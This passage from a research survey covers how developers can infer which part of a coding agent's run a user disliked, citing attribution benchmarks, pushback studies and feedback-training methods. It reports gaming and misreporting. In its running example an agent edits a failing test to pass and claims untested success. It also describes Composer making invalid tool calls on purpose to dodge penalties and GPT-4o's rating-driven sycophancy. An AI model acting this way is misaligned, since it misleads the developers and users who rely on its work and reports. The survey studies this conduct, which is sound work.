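The decisive step is hard to find in a long run partly because the run contains many mistakes. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381, or 7.6 per run, although each run had only one labelled cause. Of the other 331 mistakes, the agents later repaired 62%, and 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7% stayed unrepaired but did no harm, such as a miscount that no later step used.

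The TRAJDEBUG method therefore follows each mistake through the run:

1. At each step, a model looks for a conflict between what the agent claims or does and something else in the record, such as an instruction or a tool's output. It must quote both sides of the conflict, or it drops the candidate.
2. It groups conflicts with the same instruction or fact into one error.
3. It checks whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error had a lasting effect. Using up more than half the run before correcting an error counts as a lasting effect.
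4. It chooses the error that best explains the failure from those with lasting effects.

Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 486 failed runs, 400 from tasks with tools and simulated users and 86 from coding. Across this benchmark and earlier ones, TRAJDEBUG found the exact step 34.1% of the time on average. The same model scored 25.7% when asked directly, without TRAJDEBUG, and the best of the seven models tested that way scored 31.3%. The coding runs averaged about 120 steps, three times as long as the date-parsing run. TRAJDEBUG found the right step in 21 of the 86 coding runs, and the best models asked directly found it in 15.

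An inexact diagnosis can still help an agent. When an agent retried its failed tasks with advice from TRAJDEBUG, its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model simply asked to find the critical step raised it almost as much, to 87.3%. TRAJDEBUG had a larger advantage when the agent had to apply the advice to different tasks. Its advice raised success by 5.7 points on average, compared with 0.3 points for the simpler method.

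How much of a run is recorded also affects how often a model can find the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 220 failed runs, 44 of them by a coding agent, with the inputs and outputs of each part of the system and the software needed to rerun it. An attribution agent that could search the complete record found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised the 30% to 33%. In these tests the agent knew the correct outcome of the task. Without that, it found the right step 26% of the time with the complete record and 28% with reruns.

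In these runs, reading the log all at once was also better at finding the exact step, with 28% accuracy against 17% for reading step by step. The result was the reverse on Who&When's long logs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step inputs became too long for the model to use well. The best way to read a log therefore depends on the log and the model.

Their benchmark also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later checker should have caught a mistake and didn't, the checker's step is the decisive one. In the date-parsing run, the agent could have restored the test and repaired the parser at any time before it declared itself finished, so the decisive step is step 40 under this definition and step 12 under Who&When's.

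### Tracing an action to its cause

A system may also need to explain an action that didn't make the task fail. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories for this. In 409 of them, the behaviour to explain is an action that advanced the task. In 532 it is an unsafe action, and in 410 it is a refusal. Each trajectory has one labelled main cause, such as a user's instruction, a saved memory or a tool's output. Some unsafe actions also have a labelled chain of contributing steps.

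One of the two methods they tested adds the parts of a trajectory one at a time and measures how much each part raises the probability of the action:

score of part i = log P(action | parts 1 to i) − log P(action | parts 1 to i−1)

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing run had read a project file with the instruction "run the formatter before finishing". If reading it raised the probability of running the formatter from 2% to 40%, the file's score would be log 20, or about 3.0.

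This method ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of cases. The other method, which removes one part at a time from the complete record and measures how much less likely the action becomes, did so in 53.7%. Causes further from the action were harder to find. For unsafe actions, the removal method found 85.2% of causes immediately before the action, but only 36.8% of those further back. Both methods are deliberately simple, so better ones may do much better.

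After a thumbs-down, such a method could explain why the agent reformatted the files. A developer might then change the project file instead of retraining the agent. But the system would first have to infer that the user objected to the reformatting.

### Predicting what users pushed back on

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model can find what a user disliked. Its FeedbackTrace test uses 100 real Python coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In each, the user sent a message pushing back on something the agent had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. A language model acting as a monitor reads only the part of the session before that message. It must then name the agent's decision that most needs the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one example, the agent's cleanup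 code risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- **Verification point alignment** compares the monitor's description with a reference description of the decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. Two other language models give 1 for an equivalent description, 0.5 for an incomplete one about the same decision, and 0 otherwise.
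- **Evidence support score** is 1 if the cited evidence directly proves everything in the reference description, 0.5 if it offers only partial or indirect support, and 0 if it offers none.
- **Evidence hit rate** is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of the same pieces of evidence as the reference. A piece is a paragraph written by the agent, or a tool call with its result.

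They also tried organizing the transcript into a graph. Fixed rules, with no language model, group each user request with the actions and replies that followed it, then group these units by task and link tasks that follow or refer to one another. The table shows the average for eight models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Measure | Plain transcript | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Verification point alignment | 0.42 (0.26–0.51) | 0.47 (0.28–0.52) |
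| Evidence support score | 0.49 (0.35–0.59) | 0.54 (0.37–0.60) |
| Evidence hit rate | 0.51 (0.34–0.55) | 0.56 (0.37–0.61) |

The graph produced modest but fairly consistent gains, improving the hit rate for all eight models and the other two measures for seven. It helped most with long sessions. In the longest third, three models had an average hit rate of 0.42 with the plain transcript, and the graph raised it by 0.11. All eight models ran with reasoning off or set low, so the scores may understate what they can do.

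In other ways the test is easier than interpreting a thumbs-down. Sun and colleagues kept a session only if they found no other decision that also needed confirmation, so the test leaves out the problem of choosing between several plausible objections. They would have excluded the date-parsing run, because the edited test, the new package and the reformatting could all qualify. They also told the monitor that the session contained an important decision, and told it not to predict the user's next message. A high score would show that a model can recognize an important decision, which may not be the one a particular user minds most.

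Sun and colleagues separately tested whether monitors raise false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. Given the plain transcript, Kimi K3 raised an alarm in 50% of the sessions with such a decision and 40% of those without one, so its alarm multiplies the odds of such a decision by only 1.25. GLM-5.3 did better with the graph, raising alarms in 54% and 16% of those sessions respectively, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. It still missed nearly half the decisions, so the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that a thumbs-down was a mis-click.

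### How a failure differs from an objection

Who&When and similar benchmarks assume that the run failed and that one step was decisive. A user can dislike a run where neither is true. If the agent had repaired the parser properly but also reformatted 30 files, the task would have succeeded. Z(τ) would be 0, so no step could count as decisive, but the user might still give the run a thumbs-down.

An objection to slowness has no decisive step either. If the user would have accepted 15 minutes instead of 25, the agent would have had to save the time taken by about 16 of its 40 steps, and no particular 16 caused the delay.

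The user may also not have seen the decisive step. If they never opened the test and pressed thumbs-down because of the reformatting, an expert who correctly names step 12 as the decisive step for the parser still hasn't identified what the user objected to.

A developer could define failure as "this user would press thumbs-down". The Who&When formula would then cover successful runs too, but it could still select the wrong step. Suppose the user minded only the reformatting at step 27. Correcting step 12 and making all the later steps correct would also remove the reformatting and satisfy the user. The formula would therefore select step 12, because it comes before step 27. Changing only one step would avoid this, but the later steps may no longer make sense.

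TRAJDEBUG requires quotations, which makes invented errors less likely but creates a different problem. The user never told the agent to leave other files alone, so if nothing else in the record forbids the reformatting, the method has nothing to quote and drops the reformatting as a candidate.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts can disagree about which step was at fault even when they all agree that a run failed. Three experts independently marked any number of faulty steps in each of 289 failed runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code, so they blame different steps. Jeon and colleagues' model of punishment similarly depends on the run the person expected.

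Annotators sometimes agree more than this. Qi and colleagues asked theirs for a single cause and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 for the runs with tools and simulated users and 0.67 for the coding runs.

According to In and colleagues, scores on earlier benchmarks are low largely because the benchmarks accept only one answer. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the answers covered different experts' views. A system could use repeated answers to list the possible objections to a disliked run. If six of ten answers named the edited test and three named the reformatting, those shares could serve as a prior. The system would still have to adjust that prior for what this user saw and expected, because the answers reflect what observers in general might find wrong.

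## What records of real use show about users' objections

Records of real sessions contain what users complained about, whereas asking a model repeatedly can produce a list of what observers might find wrong in a run. People who work with a coding agent often reply to it, interrupt it or undo its work, and some publish the logs.

### What users write back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public projects. A session is a whole conversation and can contain several runs. In the September 2026 version, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

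The researchers divide pushback into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or a new direction. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without explaining what was wrong. In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. This table gives an invented example of each for the date-parsing run.

| Kind | Message | What it settles | What it leaves open |
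|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Fix the parser, not the test" | The objection is E, and the user wants a repair | Whether the user ever accepts changes to tests |
| Rejection | "Undo all of that" | The user doesn't want the changes | Whether E, D or R was the reason |
| Failure report | "Some dates still come out wrong" | The parser is still broken | Whether the user knows about the edited test |

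A rejection is therefore only slightly more informative than a thumbs-down. A correction can settle which step and which feature the user objected to.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much difference that makes for single answers. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, insert an error into good answers to difficult questions. One error removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error.

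| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The verdict alone produced about a third as much improvement as full instructions. A thumbs-down on a long agent task probably helps less, because these answers were short enough to recheck completely and the verdict was always correct.

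Interruptions show less about what the user wants, but more about when they became unhappy. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interruptions came right after the agent had finished a plan and was about to start work, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. A user who stops the agent there has probably read the plan and disliked it. Users also left about 30% of the agents' lines out of the code they saved. These omissions are a form of feedback, although some of the lines may only have been temporary.

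The 45.7% figure is approximate. Two people who labelled 90 messages agreed on 88.9% of them, but the language model that labelled the whole collection matched the agreed human labels only 67% of the time, or 79% when it only had to decide whether a message was pushback. The definition of a correction also includes cases where users change their minds halfway through a task. Those cases belong under N because the agent did nothing wrong.

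### Which faults users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. They counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 extracted the cases with quotations, checked them in a second pass and sorted them into categories. This left 16,118 validated breakdowns.

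About a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. Their counts still differ widely. Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 turns in command-line sessions, while SWE-chat found pushback in 46 of every 100 turns. Part of the difference is that Tang and colleagues counted several messages about one problem as a single breakdown. They also required evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant, so a change of plan alone didn't count.

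A breakdown can have more than one label, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%. "Editor" means the agent worked inside a code editor.

| Breakdown | All | Editor | Command line | Match in the date-parsing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | None, unless the user had set a rule |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | E |
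| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | C |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | No clear match |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Possibly E |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | D and R |
| Used commands or tools incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | None |

These shares can replace some of the invented priors. Suppose E gets the share for misread intent, C gets the share for inaccurate reports, and D and R split the share for overreach equally. No category matches S or N, so they keep their priors of 0.10 and 0.15, and the other four are scaled to sum to 0.75. The second column of results uses the original chances of a thumbs-down. The third is for a user who read only the final message and the list of changed files, and so could not notice E or C.

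| Candidate | Prior from the records | After a thumbs-down | After a thumbs-down from a user who saw little |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: edited the test | 0.34 | 47% | 15% |
| C: claimed untested success | 0.28 | 33% | 12% |
| R: reformatted 30 files | 0.06 | 7% | 28% |
| D: added a dependency | 0.06 | 6% | 22% |
| S: was slow | 0.10 | 5% | 17% |
| N: nothing the agent did | 0.15 | 2% | 6% |

The new prior makes E and C much more likely than before, but it still matters less than what the user saw. The table's high figure for C also still needs to be corrected for how noticeable the false report is. In Tang and colleagues' examples of false reports, the developer finds out because something visibly fails. In the date-parsing run, the edited test passes when the user runs it, so the false report is easier to miss.

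The number of complaints about a fault depends on how often it occurs as well as on how much users mind it. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, agents misreport their work 200 times and users object to 40 of these, while agents overreach 40 times and users object to 20. Misreporting then draws twice as many complaints. But a user whose run contains both faults is more likely to mind the overreach, because users objected to 50% of the overreaches and only 20% of the misreports. A developer who already knows which faults a run contains needs these rates, which can't be calculated from complaint counts alone.

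Users who write objections may also differ from users who only leave a rating. Someone who types a correction usually still wants the agent to finish the job, while someone who clicks thumbs-down and leaves may have given up. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their logs miss sessions where the user abandoned the agent's work. Tang and colleagues note that developers often fix small coding errors themselves without complaining. Among breakdowns with a visible resolution, developers were most likely to take over the work after the agent overreached, probably because undoing its changes is easier than explaining the problem. An objection such as R may therefore be more common than its share of the messages suggests. Neither study compares messages and ratings from the same users, so the size of these differences is unknown.

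A project's own history can improve the prior over what the user objected to. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one, and each kind of breakdown tended to recur. The prior also needs updating as agents change. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of breakdowns involving violated constraints or inaccurate reports grew, while the share involving faulty code or overreach fell.

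### Objections the user never made

Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to record only breakdowns with evidence of a developer's correction or pushback. Its first pass produced 29,896 supposed breakdowns, and the second pass discarded 46% of them. In 42% of the discarded cases, or just under a fifth of everything first extracted, the model had flagged conduct that was wrong by its own standards, such as unrequested changes that the developer hadn't complained about. The researchers call this "normative prior bias".

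A model that reads the date-parsing run after a thumbs-down could easily make the same mistake. Because it is good practice to ask before adding a package, the model might report that the user objected to the new one, although this user may add packages freely. The mistake would be harder to detect than in these logs because a bare rating has no message to check it against.

Most of the other discarded cases depended on something the log didn't show. In 36% of all the discarded cases, the model reported that the agent hadn't done something, but the agent might have done it outside the recorded conversation. An objection such as C needs particular care because, if a product's log omits some tool calls, a model may wrongly infer that the agent never ran the tests.

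The second pass worked well only with detailed instructions. When the researchers removed the descriptions of these errors from the instructions, it kept 74% of the test cases instead of 56%. They read 30 of the newly kept cases and found that 27 were wrong. With the full instructions, human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be real breakdowns.

People also find it difficult to explain a breakdown they have identified. Two researchers agreed on the kind of breakdown in 79% of a sample, but on its cause in only 65%. Causes included an ambiguous request and the agent acting before it had looked at enough of the project. The model found no reliable cause in 27% of all breakdowns, and in nearly half of those involving faulty code or inaccurate reports. The cause affects the lesson a developer draws. If the agent edited the test because "fix the failing test" was ambiguous, it should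 learn to ask, but if it hadn't read enough of the parser, it should learn to read more first.

### Learning from the code that users keep

Developers can also look at what users did with the agent's work. Wang and colleagues used records from OpenHands to train a critic, a model that reads an agent's run and predicts whether it succeeded. They split the conversations into segments of one run each.

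Their reasons for not relying on ratings included accidental clicks, the other problems mentioned earlier, and the timing of feedback, which usually comes at the end of an interaction instead of when the user became unhappy. That delay matters if the worst and last moments dominate people's judgments, as they did in the cold-water experiments.

Their main label was code survival:

survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged code / all lines the segment added or changed

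A label of 1 means the user kept all of a segment's code, and 0 means none of it remained. Only about 4% of the 151,837 segments had this label, because the researchers had to trace saved code back to the segment that produced it. About 6% had a cruder label that recorded whether the project accepted the set of changes the segment contributed to. Every segment that contributed to the same set got the same cruder label, even if later work had replaced its code.

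The other 96% of segments had no success label, so a language model marked each segment for the 24 features on the list to give the critic something to learn from. Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as insufficient testing. Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall tone and any request to undo work, and two concern infrastructure. The critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, then learned to predict the features for every segment and success for the few with a label.

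Wang and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where automatic tests decide success, scored 0.45 on code survival and 0.48 on accepted changes, so they were no better than guessing at predicting what real users keep. Training on real outcomes without the features gave 0.65 on code survival, and adding them raised it to 0.69.

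The features helped more when the critic chose between attempts. On benchmark tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed, a random choice picked a successful attempt 57.9% of the time, the critic without the features 63.6%, and the full version 73.8%. When the full version instead judged the attempts one by one and stopped at the first one it judged good, it needed 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice by 17.7 percentage points.

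These gains depended on training details. The best version counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. Counting it as a success when at least half survived reduced the AUC from 0.69 to 0.54. For accepted changes, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

Code survival is also an imperfect guide to objections. Suppose the date-parsing run changed one line in the test, two lines for the new package and 600 lines of formatting. Survival is 99.8% (602 of 603 lines) if the user restores only the test, and 0.5% if they undo only the formatting. The best version of the critic would treat both cases as the same failure. A user who objected only to the wait or the untested claim might keep every line, and the run would count as a success.

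The individual lines the user removed are more useful than the total. If a product records which step wrote each line, the removed lines can be traced to step 12 in one case and step 27 in the other. This shows only what the user undid, which may include work they didn't object to.

### Predicting one user's reaction

Tests on ordinary chat assistants give some idea of how accurately a simulated user might rate variations of a run. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than 70,000 logs of a Chinese assistant. In 40,000 sampled conversations, users pressed dislike only 65 times, but they repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times.

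In one part of the benchmark, models predict whether a user reacted well or badly to a reply, with equal numbers of each. All 26 existing models leaned towards predicting a good reaction. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1% of the replies that users liked but only 61.5% of those they disliked. Hong and colleagues then trained a model on about 17,000 replies with explicit feedback, and it recognized 82.1% of the liked replies and 72.4% of the disliked ones.

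When the trained model predicts that a user disliked a reply, the odds that the user did dislike it are about 4 times higher than before the prediction. If users dislike one reply in ten, the trained model's predictions of dislike are right only 31% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7's are right 39% of the time because it wrongly predicts dislike less often. Neither model's prediction explains the user's reaction, and the researchers acknowledge that like and dislike labels don't show why users were dissatisfied.

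Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning gave limited and inconsistent improvements. Asking the model to first infer a profile of the user raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) went further and gave a model the user's own past ratings. Their data contained 6,474 replies to 90 people planning recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study, who scored each reply they received from 1 to 5.

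The system summarizes what separated the replies that a user scored 3 from those they scored 4, and the 4s from the 5s. It uses this summary to score replies on a different kind of task, then adjusts the results to match how generously the user usually scores. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual ones, compared with 0.21 for the best general-purpose judge. Reusing the user's score from the nearest earlier example reached 0.33, so most of the system's advantage over the judge came from having the user's history.

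Even with this history, the system was poor at finding the replies that disappointed people. Its F1 score for these was 0.37, which would result, for example, if it found 37% of them and 37% of the replies it flagged had in fact disappointed people. The best judge without the history scored 0.30. The system also writes a reason for each low score it gives, but the main experiments didn't test whether these reasons agreed with the ones users had given for their own low scores. These people rated every reply, so a system with only an occasional thumbs-down would have much less history to work with.

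### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Researchers disagree about how much the content of user feedback improves a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected chat replies that had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model rewrite them, either with the user's follow-up message or from the original request alone. Using the follow-up helped on short questions written for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones. A reward model preferred the rewrite that used the follow-up in only 19% of comparisons when it was not given the feedback, and in 48% when it was.

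Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judging is at fault. They selected real conversations where only the rewrite made with feedback had fixed the user's problem. Asked to choose the better rewrite, a language model picked that one in 34% of cases when the rewriting model was strong and 54% when it was weak. Judges seemed to favour better style over corrected content. But it is hard to establish what counts as a fix in real conversations. The automatic labels for these conversations agreed only weakly with a human check, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors.

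Praise can also mislead a developer. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In some of these conversations, users praised the model for complying with a request it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reinforce this compliance.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, is a larger case of rewarding the wrong feature. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. According to OpenAI, each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said its mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback.

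The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures that included the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its account, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which involved memory and newer data.

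Developers of coding tools can learn from users' behaviour, which is harder to sway with flattery than their ratings are. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject, in a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion is small, so a rejection leaves little doubt about which step was at fault. Cursor's agent, Composer, does longer tasks and learns from signals such as whether its edits remain in the project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied message. In one comparison with real users, this training increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied messages by 3.13%.

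Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. The researchers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Its developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. An agent could learn the same habit if its developer penalizes every thumbs-down but not unnecessary questions. It would then ask about the date-parsing test even when the request already made the answer clear.

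## How far a lesson from one objection should reach

Suppose a system has correctly inferred that the user minded the agent editing the test instead of the code. The agent may never see that test fail again, so the lesson is useful only if the system can work out which other edits the user would mind.

### Three rules that fit one objection

At least three rules would explain the objection. In this table, a rule's size is the number of situations it would cover in the next few months of the user's work. The sizes and priors are invented.

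| Rule | What the agent should not do | Size | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| File rule | Edit this test file, unasked, to make it pass | 2 | 0.10 |
| Unasked-edit rule | Edit any test, unasked, to make it pass | 20 | 0.60 |
| All-edits rule | Edit any test for any reason | 200 | 0.30 |

Every situation covered by the file rule is also covered by the unasked-edit rule, and every situation covered by the unasked-edit rule is also covered by the all-edits rule.

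To compare the rules, we need the probability of this example under each one, which depends on how the example came about. Suppose someone with a rule in mind picked one of its situations at random to illustrate it. A rule of size n then had a 1/n chance of producing this example:

P(rule | example) ∝ P(rule) × 1/n

This gives 0.10 × 1/2 = 0.05 for the file rule, 0.60 × 1/20 = 0.03 for the unasked-edit rule and 0.30 × 1/200 = 0.0015 for the all-edits rule. The posteriors are therefore 61%, 37% and 2%.

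Psychologists who study generalization call this the size principle. Smaller rules become more probable because someone illustrating the all-edits rule had 200 situations to choose from and would rarely have picked one of the two in this file. More examples strengthen the effect. After three independent examples, all from this file, the factor is 1/n³ and the file rule's probability is over 99%.

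But if the example came about for some other reason, the size of the rule makes no difference. The user only judges whether the edit breaks their rule, and it breaks all three candidate rules, so the posteriors stay at the priors of 10%, 60% and 30%.

A user who gives a thumbs-down is usually reacting to what the agent did, rather than choosing a typical example of what they dislike. Here, the agent edited the date-parsing test because that test was failing. The size principle would fit better if the user had written, "For example, don't edit the date-parsing test", because then the user would have chosen the example.

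The two assumptions lead to very different behaviour. The probability that the lesson applies to a new situation is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the rules that cover that situation.

| Next situation | If the user chose the example | If the user reacted to the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The date-parsing test fails again | 100% | 100% |
| A time-zone test fails because of faulty code | 39% | 90% |
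| The user asks for the tests to match a new date format | 2% | 30% |

The 90% comes entirely from the priors, so the system needs a reason for them. There is a good one here, because a test rewritten to match faulty code can no longer catch the fault, whichever file the test is in. That reason doesn't apply when the user has asked the agent to change a test.

Earlier runs can provide firmer evidence. Suppose that last month the user asked the agent to update some tests and gave the run a thumbs-up. Someone who objected to all test edits would not have approved that run, so the all-edits rule is eliminated. The file rule rises to 14% and the unasked-edit rule to 86%. The lesson still probably covers the time-zone test, but it no longer covers updates the user requests. If there was a 20% chance that someone who minded all test edits would have approved the run anyway, perhaps without looking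 at the tests, the all-edits rule still has a probability of 8%.

The user's real rule may not be on this list. For example, the agent could follow all three rules and still write a special case into the parser for the test's date.

### Training a model on where feedback applies

Language models had trouble with scope even when users stated it. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They collected 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. The researchers wrote half of them, and GPT-4 wrote the other half.

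Suppose a user wants Python coding questions answered with code and no explanation. The C3PO method starts by having GPT-4 list the kinds of request where this feedback could matter. The training data has three parts.

| Part of the data | Example request | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic queue in Python | Follow the feedback |
| Near scope | Recommend C++ libraries for trees | Answer as before |
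| Out of scope | Say when the Haitian revolution began | Answer as before |

The model answers every request as it normally would. For in-scope requests, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

L_prefer(in scope) + λ₁ · L_copy(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_copy(near scope)

L_prefer is small when the model favours the revised answer over the original. L_copy is small when the model still produces its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set its weight.

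Stephan and colleagues compared methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (from −1 to 1) and how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply (from 0 to 1).

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
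| Preference training on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt already included an instruction to use the feedback only where it applied. Asking the model to reason first about where it applied made the model more cautious everywhere, including where the user wanted the feedback followed. Preference training only on requests within the feedback's scope changed behaviour more outside that scope than inside it. To teach the lesson from E, a developer therefore also needs examples of legitimate test edits, such as updates after a deliberate change of date format.

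Each piece of feedback used in C3PO included a rough indication of where it applied, which a thumbs-down lacks. With only a rating, GPT-4 would have to guess where the objection applied before writing examples inside and outside that scope, and training would then build that guess into the model.

Other researchers have kept the feedback as text. A survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, classifies feedback partly by how long it lasts. A comment in a prompt affects one episode, a comment stored in memory can affect later ones, and training affects all future interactions. The survey warns that stored feedback can also perpetuate errors.

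### Inferring written preferences from edits

A system can limit a lesson by storing it with the situation that produced it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework called PRELUDE, where an agent infers a written preference from the changes a user makes to its text. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

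1. It finds the past documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It combines these into one description and writes its answer accordingly.
3. If the user edits the answer substantially, a language model writes a preference that would explain the edits.
4. CIPHER stores that preference with a numerical representation of the document.

Gao and colleagues tested it over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4. The user's preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, summaries of encyclopedia pages had to use bullet points, while summaries of news articles had to suit young children. The agent didn't know which kind of document it had. This table shows how many tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced in total.

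| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Best version of CIPHER for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning one general preference was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suited one kind of document was wrong for the others. CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Even so, the preference it inferred for summaries was closest to the right one in only 48% to 57% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing.

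CIPHER assumes that similar documents call for similar treatment. That works for a preference about bullet points but is less reliable for E. A request to repair date parsing and a request to change the date format involve the same files and much of the same vocabulary, yet the user wants the tests left alone during the repair and rewritten for the format change.

### Asking before acting and learning afterwards

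Another way to find a lesson's limits is to let the user correct it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PAHF, in which the agent looks for relevant preferences in its memory, asks a question if the request is still ambiguous, acts, and revises its memory if the user objects. In one example, the agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke, then brings her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when sleepy, and the agent adds that exception to its memory.

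The researchers simulated 40 people giving instructions to a household robot and 20 people shopping online. The agents first learned each person's preferences and took a test without feedback. The preferences then changed, and the agents learned again and took another test. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly.

| Method | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
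|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household task, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than an agent with no memory after preferences changed. Its notes made requests seem clear, so it stopped asking. A system that stores "never edit tests" after one thumbs-down could fail in the same way, since the agent would see no reason to ask whether the rule still holds.

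Corrections accounted for most of PAHF's final accuracy. Questions mainly prevented early mistakes, and the researchers calculate how much they can help. Over T tasks, if a share γ are ambiguous and preferences change K times, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

K + γ · T · m^(−k)

where k is the number of questions the agent asks about each ambiguous task and m is the number of equally likely answers to each question. With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, two yes-or-no questions reduce the second term from 200 to 50. The calculation assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change. The simulated users did so in words, and the shoppers even named the feature that had ruled a product out, which is far more than a thumbs-down provides.

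### Stored lessons in the wrong place

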